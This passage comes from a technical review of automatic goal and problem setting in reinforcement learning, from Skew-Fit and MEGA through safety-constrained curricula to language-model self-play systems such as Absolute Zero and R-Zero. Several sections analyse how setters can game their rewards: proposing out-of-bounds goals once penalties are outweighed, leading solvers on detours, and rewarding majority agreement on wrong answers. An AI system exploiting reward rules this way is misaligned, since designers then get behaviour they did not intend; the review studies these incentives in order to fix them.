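An α of −1 makes the goals uniform in one step but is more sensitive to errors in the density estimates. If the system underestimates a state's density by a factor of ten, that state gets ten times too much weight with α = −1 and about three times too much with α = −0.5. Early estimates are poor, so in the image experiments the generator trains without reweighting for at least the first 5,000 steps.

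The setter can also skip the generator and use a stored picture from the reweighted sample as the goal. Pong's group did this in most of its image experiments. Every goal then shows something that has happened, but the setter can't propose anything new.

### The convergence result and its assumptions

Pong and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all the states that can occur, even though the system doesn't know at the start which states those are. The conditions are that each round raises the entropy of the goals unless they are already uniform, and that a small change in one round causes only a small change in the next. Entropy then can't level off below its maximum. With exact density estimates, any α from −1 up to but not including 0 raises entropy. If the estimates are inexact but their logarithms are positively correlated with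 those of the true densities, a negative α close enough to 0 still raises it.

The proof assumes that the states the solver reaches have at least as much entropy as its goals. Without this assumption, as the group points out, a solver could ignore its goals and stay where it is. A solver that tries to reach its goals but often fails can also violate the assumption. Suppose the solver in the example above always reaches the first state when asked, but ends up there half the time when asked to reach either of the other two. Goals in the proportions 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15 then lead to visits in the proportions 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The entropy of these visits is 0.64 nats, hardly more than the original 0.61. If the solver never improves, repeating the process with α = −0.5 means the first state's share of visits settles at about 79 per cent. Skew-Fit therefore needs a solver that keeps learning,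 which the proof doesn't guarantee.

A second assumption is that every possible state keeps some chance of a visit (full support). The paper meets it by using a solver that sometimes acts at random, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. A world where the agent can fall off a cliff or break a cup fails this condition, because the agent can't return to its earlier state. Even when the assumption holds, the chance of a visit can still be tiny. If a state requires 20 correct choices in a row from ten possible actions, random actions will reach it on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of visited states in each round, so it shows where the process ends up but not how long it takes.

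Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the designers describe the states. Pitis and colleagues raise this as a problem for any method that maximizes entropy over continuous goals. For example, if goals on a round floor are spread evenly over distance and direction from the centre, they are denser near the centre. A uniform distribution also gives harmful states as much weight as harmless ones.

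### Simulated rooms, mazes and robot arms

Pong's group first tested the setter with a solver that was already almost perfect. The agent was a point on a floor with four rooms, and it could jump to any goal with only a small random error. The error was too small to carry it into another room by chance, so it could explore the other rooms only if the goals spread. Without reweighting, the goals stayed near the starting position, but with α = −1 they soon covered all four rooms almost evenly.

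In the second test, a four-legged robot had to learn to walk while exploring a labyrinth. The group ran each method six times, and only Skew-Fit made significant progress. The other methods included hindsight relabelling, a version of Goal GAN and a bonus for rarely visited states. Those that set goals mostly chose ones near the start. For this task the group set α to −2.5, which is outside the range the proof covers and, as the table shows, would overshoot if the density estimates were exact. This value worked here, perhaps because the generator's estimates are smoother than the true densities.

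In three further tasks, a simulated arm had to open a door, push a puck or lift an object, using images. The group measured how far each result was from its goal, with goals drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Skew-Fit came closer than the other methods, again over six runs each. On the pushing task, reweighting halved the final distance compared with the same system at α = 0. Without reweighting, the generated pictures always showed the door closed and usually showed the puck in its starting position, while Skew-Fit's showed the door at many angles and the puck all over the table, which helps explain the improvement.

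In the lifting task, a few accidental lifts gave Skew-Fit rare pictures of the lifted object. The setter proposed those pictures as goals more often, and the arm lifted the object more and more as training went on. With most of the other methods, the arm lifted the object about as often late in training as it had after the first 100,000 steps.

The original RIG trained its autoencoder beforehand on an even mix of images from each task. Pong's group left out this step when comparing against RIG so that no method had an advantage. This is fair, because a robot in a new place has no such images, but RIG may do better where engineers can supply them.

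### The door experiment

The group then placed a real robot arm in front of a door on a table. The agent controlled the arm from camera images, moving the hand by up to a centimetre at a time, up to ten times a second. Nobody gave it goals, demonstrations or rewards, or reset the scene between attempts, so each attempt began with the hand and door where the previous one had left them.

After every seven and a half minutes of practice, the researchers gave the arm five goal images and judged by eye whether the door ended up at the right angle. With Skew-Fit, the arm occasionally succeeded after three hours and almost always after five and a half. The group reports a learning time of about five hours and a success rate of 95 per cent. With RIG, the arm only began to open the door after five hours.

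This was the first robot to learn door opening by itself without a hand-written reward for the task. The result is strong evidence that the method works outside a simulator. However, the group trained only one agent with each method, so the evidence about how much faster it is than RIG is weak. The designers also kept the problem small. The hand could move only within a 10-centimetre cube and the door opened to at most 45 degrees, so almost everything the arm could do was relevant to the door. Because a door can be closed again, the robot could also practise without a person resetting it, as the convergence proof requires.

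### Variety compared with intermediate difficulty

Spreading goals evenly is a slow way to explore. If the solver knows a square region of 100 by 100 cells, only 396 of the 10,000 cells lie on the edge, so about 4 per cent of uniformly chosen goals take it to the border of what it knows. MEGA, the method of Pitis and colleagues, chooses goals at the border instead. It draws 100 past states from memory, removes those that the solver seems unlikely to reach, and picks the remaining state with the lowest density as the goal. Once the solver gets there, it acts more randomly to find something new.

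Pitis's group compared MEGA with a Skew-Fit-like rule that sampled past states evenly and a rule that preferred goals of intermediate difficulty. All three used the same learning algorithm and the same memory of past states, and each was run three times. In a maze with a moving point, only MEGA reached the far corner within a million steps. In a U-shaped maze with a four-legged robot, MEGA and the intermediate-difficulty rule both succeeded, but the even-sampling rule did not. The group found that MEGA explores in all directions at once, while the difficulty rule explores far in a few directions and neglects easy goals that might lead to new paths. Neglecting those goals does little harm in a U-shaped maze, which has only one path.

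MEGA can also serve a target task. A variant called OMEGA gives the solver one of the wanted goals with probability

1 / max(D − 3, 1),

where D measures how poorly the states reached so far cover the wanted goals. At first there is no overlap, so D is infinite and the solver gets only practice goals. When D has fallen to 13, one goal in ten is a wanted one, and when it reaches 4, all of them are. On a task of stacking two blocks, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps because it kept choosing difficult positions beyond the edge of the table. OMEGA remained stable because it had switched to the wanted goals.

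Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty works better than choosing rare ones once the solver has explored the environment. In Castanet and colleagues' particle experiments, MEGA discovered all the reachable goals, but its success rate on them then levelled off in almost every environment. Density estimates include accidental visits, so a corner that the solver has often reached by chance no longer counts as rare, even if the solver usually fails to get there on purpose. A setter that selects only for rarity therefore doesn't favour it. This is also why MEGA didn't recover when the researchers added walls during training.

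In their later work on image goals, Castanet and colleagues combined the two criteria, using variety to train the autoencoder and difficulty to choose among the goals it produced. They show that Skew-Fit's reweighting is a special case of a general technique for preparing a model for the worst data it might encounter. They also explain that Skew-Fit can be unstable because it uses the density estimate to compute each picture's weight individually, so a slight change in the estimate can change the weight abruptly. In their experiments with mazes and a robot arm confined by walls, Skew-Fit often got past the point where RIG got stuck, but not reliably. Their own system, DRAG, uses a slowly learning network to assign the weights, so that similar pictures get similar weights. It achieved higher and steadier coverage, measured as the average success over reachable goals.

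Adding MEGA's rule to DRAG did not improve it further, presumably because the autoencoder already supplied enough variety. The smooth preference for intermediate difficulty helped, but the researchers note that choosing goals by difficulty is usually ineffective with an ordinary autoencoder, which poorly represents the goals the solver hasn't mastered.

*Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2023) combines the criteria by multiplying Skew-Fit's weight by U(g), the amount by which several networks disagree about how well the solver will do on goal g. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) had already used such disagreement to find goals of intermediate difficulty. Kim and colleagues prove that if the solver always reaches its goals and the networks tend to disagree more about rarer states, their rule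 raises the entropy of visited states faster in the long run than uniform goals do. They extend the result to solvers that sometimes fail, if the rule also favours goals that lead to new states. In experiments with five runs per task, their method outperformed Skew-Fit and RIG on mazes and robot arms, with both images and plain coordinates as input.

### New sights that the robot can't control

A goal setter that seeks variety may concentrate on things that change regardless of what the agent does. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that keeps showing new pictures. Suppose a robot can turn towards a door with ten distinguishable positions or a screen that shows a thousand different pictures. If its goals are spread uniformly over everything it can see, 99 per cent of them will be pictures on the screen, and the robot cannot control which picture appears. Skew-Fit's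 theorem still holds, because the pictures are possible states, but most of the practice is wasted.

Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) found in *GRIMGEP* that such distractions led Skew-Fit to choose too many impossible goals and to forget skills it had learned. Their solution uses learning progress, as SAGG-RIAC does. The system sorts the images it has seen into clusters and picks a cluster where the solver's results have changed, and Skew-Fit chooses a goal only from that cluster. Results on the screen's pictures hardly change, so the system seldom picks them. This improved performance considerably in a simulated 3D world with distractors. However, the system sorts images with a ready-made object detector, which limits the method to scenes with realistic objects.

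### Later methods that seek rarely visited states

Some later systems learn a model of the environment and use it to explore. LEXA, introduced in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), trains one policy to explore and another to reach goal images. Its final errors on two tasks were 0.023 and 0.014, compared with 0.049 and 0.018 for Skew-Fit. LEXA can replace the distance between codes with a learned estimate of the time it takes to get from one image to the other. This helped with small objects such as a light switch, which hardly affect the image as a whole. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) gave both MEGA and Skew-Fit a learned model of this kind, and its version of MEGA had more success than the original.

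MEGA's idea of starting from the border of the known region is still in use. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends the agent first to a subgoal on that border and then towards the main goal. It differs from MEGA mainly in how it picks the subgoal.

A rarely visited state may be rare because the agent can't get to it from where it is. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, illustrate this with two separate rooms, in one of which the agent seldom starts. A setter that looks only for rare states keeps proposing goals in that room even when the agent is in the other. SUN instead scores each goal by

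V(s, g) / n(g),

where n(g) is the number of visits to the goal so far. V(s, g) is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps the solver needs to get from its current state s to the goal and γ is slightly less than 1. V is zero for a goal that the solver can't reach. The table shows three cases with γ = 0.99.

| Goal | V | Visits | SUN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps away | 0.90 | 50 | 0.018 |
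| 100 steps away | 0.37 | 5 | 0.073 |
| In the other room | 0 | 1 | 0 |

SUN chooses the second goal, although visit counts alone would favour the third. If V later falls below what it was when SUN chose the goal, SUN drops that goal and picks another. This helps in a world with traps, where a goal may become unreachable halfway through an episode.

Yang and colleagues ran each method 20 times on grids, mazes and control tasks. They measured coverage as the share of the goal space the agent had visited at least once, so a high score doesn't mean the agent can reliably return to those places. Averaged over training, coverage was 0.86 for SUN, 0.79 for AdaGoal, 0.74 for DISCOVER and 0.40 for random exploration. AdaGoal and DISCOVER measure novelty by disagreement among networks. In the two grids with unreachable areas, choosing goals by novelty alone picked unreachable ones about eight times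 as often as SUN did. The experiments didn't include Skew-Fit or MEGA, but the researchers report that AdaGoal and DISCOVER had beaten MEGA in earlier work.

On one task, the swinging pendulum, SUN's visits to states became less even as training went on. A pendulum must swing back and forth through the same low positions to build up speed, so it passes through common states many times for each visit to a rare one. An agent that can reach every state may therefore still be unable to visit them all equally often.

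SUN also doesn't replace Skew-Fit when goals are camera images. Almost every image is unique, so nearly all have the same count, and n(g) no longer distinguishes rare states from common ones. Yang and colleagues suggest combining V with another measure of novelty in such cases.

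## What keeps the proposed goals within bounds

The setters' main rewards depend on how often the solver succeeds, how long it takes, whether it fails, or how rarely a state comes up, not on whether anyone wants the goal reached. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to do flips. Flips would be difficult and new to the car, so a setter could easily earn reward for proposing them, but they would be little use on the road.

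Designers therefore add further rules. The strictest rules make certain goals impossible to propose. Looser ones only reduce the setter's reward for proposing those goals, so its main reward can still outweigh the penalty.

### The choice of goal space

A setter can propose only goals that it can express, whatever its reward. When goals are pictures of past states, the robot's physical limits restrict them in a similar way. Skew-Fit's robot arm could reach little besides the door, so its goal images showed little else. A narrow goal space also excludes useful goals that the designers didn't think of, such as the towers that Alice propped up with the robot's arm.

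A goal space doesn't restrict how the solver reaches a goal. If the goal specifies only the robot's position, the solver can knock over anything on the way and still succeed. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) reports this problem in tests of CDP, an earlier method that confines goals to regions people prefer. In a round room with four hazardous areas, CDP found varied and safe goals, but the agent reached some of them by unsafe paths.

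### Rejection and penalties on OpenAI's robot arm

In asymmetric self-play, any arrangement of objects that Alice produces could become a goal. Plappert and colleagues therefore have a program check each arrangement before Bob's turn, in this order:

1. If no object has moved, the program rejects the goal and ends the episode. Bob could otherwise succeed by doing nothing.
2. If an object has left the table, the program also rejects the goal and ends the episode.
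3. If an object lies outside the placement area, which is the space that the arm can reach and the camera can see, the program accepts the goal but takes 3 points from Alice.

An accepted goal earns Alice 1 point, plus 5 if Bob fails. The table shows her total for one goal.

| Alice's goal | Bob succeeds | Bob fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 (Bob gets no turn) | 0 (Bob gets no turn) |
| Inside the placement area | 1 | 6 |
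| Outside the placement area | −2 | 3 |

Alice does best with a permitted goal that Bob fails. But a goal outside the area that he fails earns her 3 points, more than the 1 point for a permitted goal that he solves. If Bob fails permitted goals with probability p and outside goals with probability q, Alice earns 1 + 5p on average for the former and −2 + 5q for the latter. The outside goal pays more when

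q − p > 0.6.

While Bob fails at least 40 per cent of permitted goals, no out-of-bounds goal can earn a higher average reward than a permitted one. Once he solves nearly all permitted goals, an out-of-bounds goal earns more if he fails it more than about 60 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore becomes less effective at deterring out-of-bounds goals as Bob improves.

Alice has an even stronger incentive to set an outside goal at the start of an episode, when one failure by Bob can earn her 25 points over the five goals but the penalty for one outside goal is 3. If Bob would otherwise solve all five, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, an outside goal increases her expected reward when it raises his chance of failure by more than 0.12. The penalty would have to be 25 points to remove the incentive completely. These figures are calculated from the reward rules and don't show what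 Alice learned to do. The incentive would do little harm here because the penalty is meant to keep objects in view, but the same penalty would be a poor way to keep a setter out of a dangerous area.

Rejection works better because Alice gets no reward for a rejected goal, however likely Bob would have been to fail it. She also loses any reward she could have earned in the rest of the episode, and Bob never practises the goal.

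However, the program checks the arrangement only after Alice has finished her turn, when the object has already fallen off the table. A simulator can reset the scene, but on a real table the check would keep the goal out of Bob's training without protecting the object. The check also covers only where the objects end up, so Alice can handle them roughly as long as they stay on the table.

### A share in the target-task reward

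AMIGo's setter can lead the solver away from the target task. Once the solver can complete that task quickly, it also reaches the tiles along the way quickly, and the setter loses 0.3 for proposing any of them. The setter earns 0.7 for a tile that takes longer to reach, even if the tile lies in the wrong direction. Campero and colleagues therefore also give the setter the target-task reward whenever the solver completes the task, regardless of which tile the setter proposed.

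This makes detours less attractive but doesn't rule them out. Suppose the two rewards count equally and completing the target task quickly is worth 0.9. The setter then earns −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 for a tile on the way to the target, but 0.7 for a slow detour after which the solver never reaches the target. The setter does best with a tile that takes a while to reach but leaves time for the target task, because it then collects both rewards.

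Even on the medium maze, the shared reward reduced the steps the solver needed from 50 million to 8 million. But the setter gets no share until the solver first completes the target task, so the shared reward can't steer the earliest goals. Presumably it helps by making better use of the first few successes. It also doesn't cover anything the target-task reward leaves out. If the task is to reach a ball, the setter earns the same share whether or not the solver damages something on the way. The shared reward can't help systems that have no target task during practice, such as OpenAI's arm or Skew-Fit's door robot.

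### A pull towards desired goals

Racanière's group had a way to steer the setter with examples of desired goals instead of a reward. A fourth network, the discriminator, gives every goal g a score D(g). It learns to give low scores to the examples and high scores to the setter's proposals by minimising

E[ D(g) ] − E[ D(S(z, f)) ],

where the first average is over the examples and S(z, f) is a goal from the setter. The setter adds β E[ D(S(z, f)) ] to its three other losses, so it can reduce its total loss by proposing goals that resemble the examples. The constant β determines how strong this pull is. The group used a Wasserstein discriminator, a kind that can indicate which way to move even when the two sets of goals don't overlap. This matters early in training, when the setter's easy goals may look nothing like the desired ones.

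The group tested the extra loss on two tasks, with three runs per condition. In the room with coloured objects, the desired goals were pairs drawn from 12 bright colours. A solver trained only on these pairs learned nothing, because random behaviour almost never produced one. With the ordinary setter, the solver eventually learned them, and with the extra loss it learned them much sooner. Despite the narrower focus, it did no worse on randomly chosen colour pairs.

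The result was more mixed in the alchemy grid, where the desired goals were the hardest and required the solver to combine half the objects. Training directly on these goals worked better at first, because the setter still had to learn which objects were possible in each new grid. The setter with the extra loss later overtook direct training and led to mastery sooner. Its advantage over the ordinary setter was smaller than in the coloured room, partly because the solver could sometimes achieve the desired goals even early in training.

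The extra loss doesn't exclude any goal. A setter given examples of ordinary car journeys could still propose flipping the car if the other three losses favoured it strongly enough. The examples also show which goals practice should lead to, but not what the solver should avoid on the way.

### Practice goals inside hazards

Moving practice goals towards the desired goals made training less safe in a maze with a hazardous area. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied CURROT, which gradually moves practice goals towards the desired ones as long as the agent earns enough reward. The agent started in the bottom left corner, and the hazardous area lay between that corner and the desired goals along the top. CURROT placed many early goals inside the hazardous area because it measured only the distance to the desired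 goals and the agent's reward.

Koprulu's group developed a safer version, SCG. It uses a cost, a number separate from the reward that rises when the agent enters a hazard. SCG works in three phases:

1. It favours goals on which the agent has recently incurred little cost.
2. Once the typical cost is low enough, it favours goals that bring high reward.
3. Once the typical reward is high enough, it moves towards the desired goals, using only practice goals with enough predicted reward and a low enough predicted cost.

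The learning algorithm is also designed to keep the agent's average cost within a limit, which was zero in these experiments. Safety during training was measured by adding up the amounts by which the expected cost on the practice goals exceeded this limit.

The main tests were a maze, with ten runs per method, and two simulated robot tasks, driving a car to a goal and pushing a box to a goal, with five runs each. SCG reached zero final cost and the highest median success rate on all three. It also had the fewest violations during training among the methods that reached zero final cost. CURROT's final policies had zero cost too, and in the maze they always succeeded, but the agent had entered the hazards far more often while learning. Testing only the final policies would have missed this difference. Goal GAN did worse on both safety and success.

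The group also tried subtracting the cost from the reward while keeping CURROT's rule for choosing goals. In the maze, this version had about as few violations as SCG, or fewer, but its success varied from run to run. Combining reward and cost into a single number means a large reward can offset a cost, much as Bob's failure can offset Alice's penalty.

SCG doesn't guarantee safety. Its choice of goals is based on predicted cost, and in the maze the limit for a practice goal was 0.25, the same as the cost of entering the hazard. This allowed some risk on individual goals, even though the target cost for the policy was zero. If all the initial goals are unsafe, SCG may take several rounds to find safe ones, and the agent enters hazards in the meantime. Most importantly, designers have to know the hazards in advance and write a cost for them.

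### Guidance from people and language models

People can often recognise bad behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule against. Most recent work on using this judgement to guide agents concerns skill discovery, in which an agent learns many behaviours without a target task. A code selects each behaviour, much as a goal does in the systems above, and the agent earns reward for making the behaviours different from one another. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang and Moerland, 2025) describes a simulated cheetah that, without guidance, learned to roll in every direction, when people would prefer it to run.

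Two methods use human labels. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people name the kind of behaviour they see, such as running, walking or jumping, and the system requests labels only when it needs them. *COLLIE* (2026) uses a small number of human labels to steer the agent towards wanted behaviours and away from hazards, and needs no further training to apply them.

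Hussonnois and colleagues use comparisons instead of labels. In their method, HaSD, a person sees records of two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. A network learns a reward that predicts these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two records, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If R₁ is higher by 1, for example, this chance is about 73 per cent. The agent then learns from the sum

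r = α r_human + r_variety,

where r_human is the learned reward, r_variety rewards different behaviours, and α determines how much human preferences count. Because the comparisons cover whole stretches of behaviour, HaSD can discourage an unsafe route to a safe place, which CDP can't.

In the room with four hazardous areas, the group trained a controller to reach 1,000 random safe goals by choosing among the learned behaviours. The controller received no information about the hazards. The table shows averages over nine runs.

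| How the agent learned its behaviours | Goals reached | Cost from hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Variety only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and human preferences together (HaSD) | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Human preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD reduced the cost by 44 per cent and reached nearly as many goals, but its agent still entered the hazards. Putting preferences first was safer, but the agent learned too few behaviours to reach many of the goals.

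A formula supplied most of the "human" preferences in these experiments. The researchers also trained a reward on 1,400 of their own comparisons, which took an hour to collect, and got similar though noisier results. But with only 40 comparisons, the behaviours were about as unsafe as with no guidance. A negative α would lead the agent to learn behaviours that people dislike.

A language model or similar system can replace some of this human effort. Yang and Moerland's method, FoG, uses a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) to score states by how well they fit a person's intentions, then multiplies the reward for variety by that score. Multiplying is stricter than adding a penalty because a score near zero removes nearly all the reward, however unusual the state is. With FoG, the agent learned to avoid flipping, rolling and hazardous areas, whether its input was camera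 images or direct readings of the robot's state. The method's safety depends on the foundation model's judgement, and an error there would affect every behaviour the agent learns.

### Overriding dangerous actions

All these methods change what the agent practises or the reward it receives, but the agent can still take a dangerous action while it learns. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that robots need safeguards during operation even if their training included safety constraints. Such constraints usually limit the average penalty for unsafe behaviour, which can be low even if disasters occasionally happen.

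Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, override dangerous actions instead of restricting the goals. They first train a safety policy in simulation, where they can start it from any state, including ones close to failure. This policy never receives a goal and only learns to return to safe conditions. They then freeze the safety policy and train a goal-conditioned policy on random goals.

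At every step, each policy outputs an action. The system estimates how long the safety policy would need to return the robot to safety, and how close the robot would come to failure, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the system takes the safety policy's action.

The tests used a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole. Both fail quickly if the agent acts at random or does nothing. The worst cart run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps and the worst drone run had 7 in a million, while some runs had none. An ordinary goal-conditioned learner made far more mistakes.

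The cart reached only about 70 per cent of its goals, compared with 98 per cent for the ordinary learner, partly because the safety policy took over before the cart could reach some goals near the end of the track. The override thus puts some goals out of reach even though they remain in the goal space. With a stricter threshold, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few goals. The drone reached nearly as many goals as it did without protection, though the results varied more.

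The number of mistakes depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. Of the four policies the researchers trained for the cart, one allowed no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another allowed more than 25 in its worst run. All the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. The counts exclude all failures during the safety policy's training, which took two million steps for the cart. Those failures were harmless only because they happened in a simulator.

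*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) is more cautious about unfamiliar states. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of which states are safe. If a promising state on the way to the goal is safe only on the optimistic estimate, the agent gathers information from nearby states that are safe on the pessimistic estimate instead of going there. It replans whenever its next step would take it out of the region from which it can safely return.

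### Damage that can't be undone

The ability to return matters because some actions cannot be undone, and a setter that seeks variety may favour them. Suppose an intact cup can stand at any of 100 places on a table, and each half of a broken cup can lie at any of the same 100 places. There are 100 states with an intact cup and 10,000 with a broken one. If the setter spreads its goals evenly over these states, 99 per cent of the goals will show a broken cup. A single accidental break could start this, because Skew-Fit would give a picture of a broken cup the same extra weight it gave the rare pictures of a lifted object.

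Irreversible damage is easy to miss in a simulator because each reset replaces the broken cup. A robot that practises without resets may become unable to reach most of its goals. If researchers measure coverage only over goals that are still reachable, they may miss this loss, because a robot that has broken everything could still get a perfect score.

Detecting permanent damage is also difficult. Methods for training without resets usually alternate between attempting a task and returning to the start, so they depend on actions being reversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that learned detectors can't reliably distinguish a state the robot can never leave from one where it is harmlessly standing still. The benchmark provides an exact test of whether a reset is needed and lets researchers vary how reversible the environment is, so that they can measure where each method begins to fail.

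Even a perfect detector would recognise permanent damage only after it had happened. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the problem with a choice between two untried actions. One leads permanently to Heaven and the other to Hell, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. It can therefore reach Heaven only by taking an action that may lead to Hell instead. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result here without further assumptions.

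Many theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming the environment resets or the agent can always get back. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as successful if it does as well as it can there. The paper instead lets the agent ask for help, so it can learn about a dangerous action without trying it.

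## Language models that write problems for themselves

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used language models as both the setter and the solver. The setter writes a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and the solver writes an answer. They may be one model with two sets of instructions or two copies that train separately. Reinforcement learning already worked well for language models on problems with checkable answers, but people had to collect the problems. Some methods still use human questions but not the answers, as *LongZero* (2026) notes, while others have the model write the questions too.

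One distance rule can check all of a robot's goals, which are points on a floor or arrangements of blocks, but a language model can propose nearly anything that can be written as text. A written problem may be ambiguous, have no solution, or have a solution that nobody knows. The system must check both that the problem is sound and that the answer is right. Most systems do this by running a program, using a proof checker, or taking a majority vote among the solver's answers.

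Language models also start with far more ability than an untrained robot. The Ant could reach almost nothing at first, whereas a language model can solve some problems immediately and write sensible ones before any training as a setter.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles and used a Python interpreter as the judge. Every problem consists of a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, a program may double a number and add 1, so the input 3 gives the output 7. The system hides one of these parts from the solver:

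- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works counts.
- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also handle the hidden half.

For deduction and abduction, the setter writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on the input to get the output. For induction, the setter takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description. Every accepted problem therefore has a known answer, as in asymmetric self-play, where Alice reaches each goal before Bob tries.

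The interpreter rejects a program that crashes, returns nothing, uses certain risky packages, or gives different outputs in two runs. A random program that gives an unusual output 5 per cent of the time would still pass the two-run check about nine times in ten.

Let r be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. For a valid problem, the setter's reward is

0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

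Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the most reward for the hardest problem that the solver solves at least once. The setter's average reward is still highest at a more moderate difficulty, because the solver usually fails every attempt at much harder problems and the setter then earns nothing. If the solver makes eight attempts, each with chance p of success, the setter earns 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸ on average, which peaks when p is about 26 per cent.

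Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The setter's prompt also includes some earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

The group tested its models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Its overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-collected problems.

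That rival had started from Qwen's general model instead of the coding one. When Zhao's group also started from the general model, self-play raised its overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. That is below the rival's 48.6 but about equal to the 46.7 of Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Self-play can evidently replace a lot of human-written training material, but the record score depended partly on the choice of starting model. Larger coding models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2, and some of its reasoning was worrying, as the next section discusses.

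Training the setter contributed surprisingly little. With an untrained setter, the general model reached 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7 for the full method. Without the earlier problems as examples, it reached only 43.8, so the examples mattered more than the setter's reward. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter. They made two copies of a model, a setter and a solver, and trained each in turn while the other stayed fixed. The setter writes mathematics problems. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If a is the share of answers that agree with the official one, the setter earns

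1 − 2 |a − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. After its own training, the setter writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

The formula measures how often the answers agree, not whether they are correct, although it looks like a preference for intermediate difficulty. Suppose five of the ten answers are 12 and the other five all differ. The setter earns the full reward, and the solver then learns to answer 12 even if that is wrong. A question with exactly two natural readings could also split the answers evenly and earn the full reward. Huang and colleagues intend the filter to remove ambiguous questions, which tend to produce scattered answers, but it would keep this one.

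R-Zero nevertheless worked well in short runs. It raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.6 to 53.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Absolute Zero reached 46.4 and 52.7 with the same models. R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised code, so the comparison doesn't show that voting is better than an outside checker. With an untrained setter, the smaller model still made about a third of R-Zero's gain and the larger about two-thirds.

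A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round of training, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before it declined. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent of the official answers were correct in the first round, and that this share fell as the problems became harder. A robot's distance rule is equally accurate for easy and hard goals, but the majority answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, so a setter that makes problems harder also makes the success test less accurate.

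*CoVerRL* calls a related failure the consensus trap. When training rewards agreement, the solver's answers become more alike, and it grows more confident in errors it makes consistently. CoVerRL also trains the model as a verifier to filter out these errors. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the setter when several solvers disagree, because a single model can't detect a mistake it always makes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives a setter like R-Zero's a few human-written problems as examples.

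*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues against rewarding the setter for the solver's uncertainty, because uncertainty measures how confused the solver is rather than whether a problem would help it learn to use tools. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the setter earns more when the solver scores badly. The method penalizes the setter for moving too far from the original model, to keep it from writing gibberish.

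### Keeping bad problems out, or marking answers correctly

An outside checker can keep unsound problems out of training and mark the solver's answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested these two uses separately. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. A gate admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any readable proposal could enter.

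The solver's reward came from either the interpreter's output or agreement among 16 of the solver's own answers. The setter earned more when the solver failed, as judged against either the interpreter's output or the output the setter had claimed. The group repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, where every valid program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows the final accuracy. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language.

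| Gate | Basis of setter's reward | Basis of solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Setter's claim | Interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
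| Off | Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

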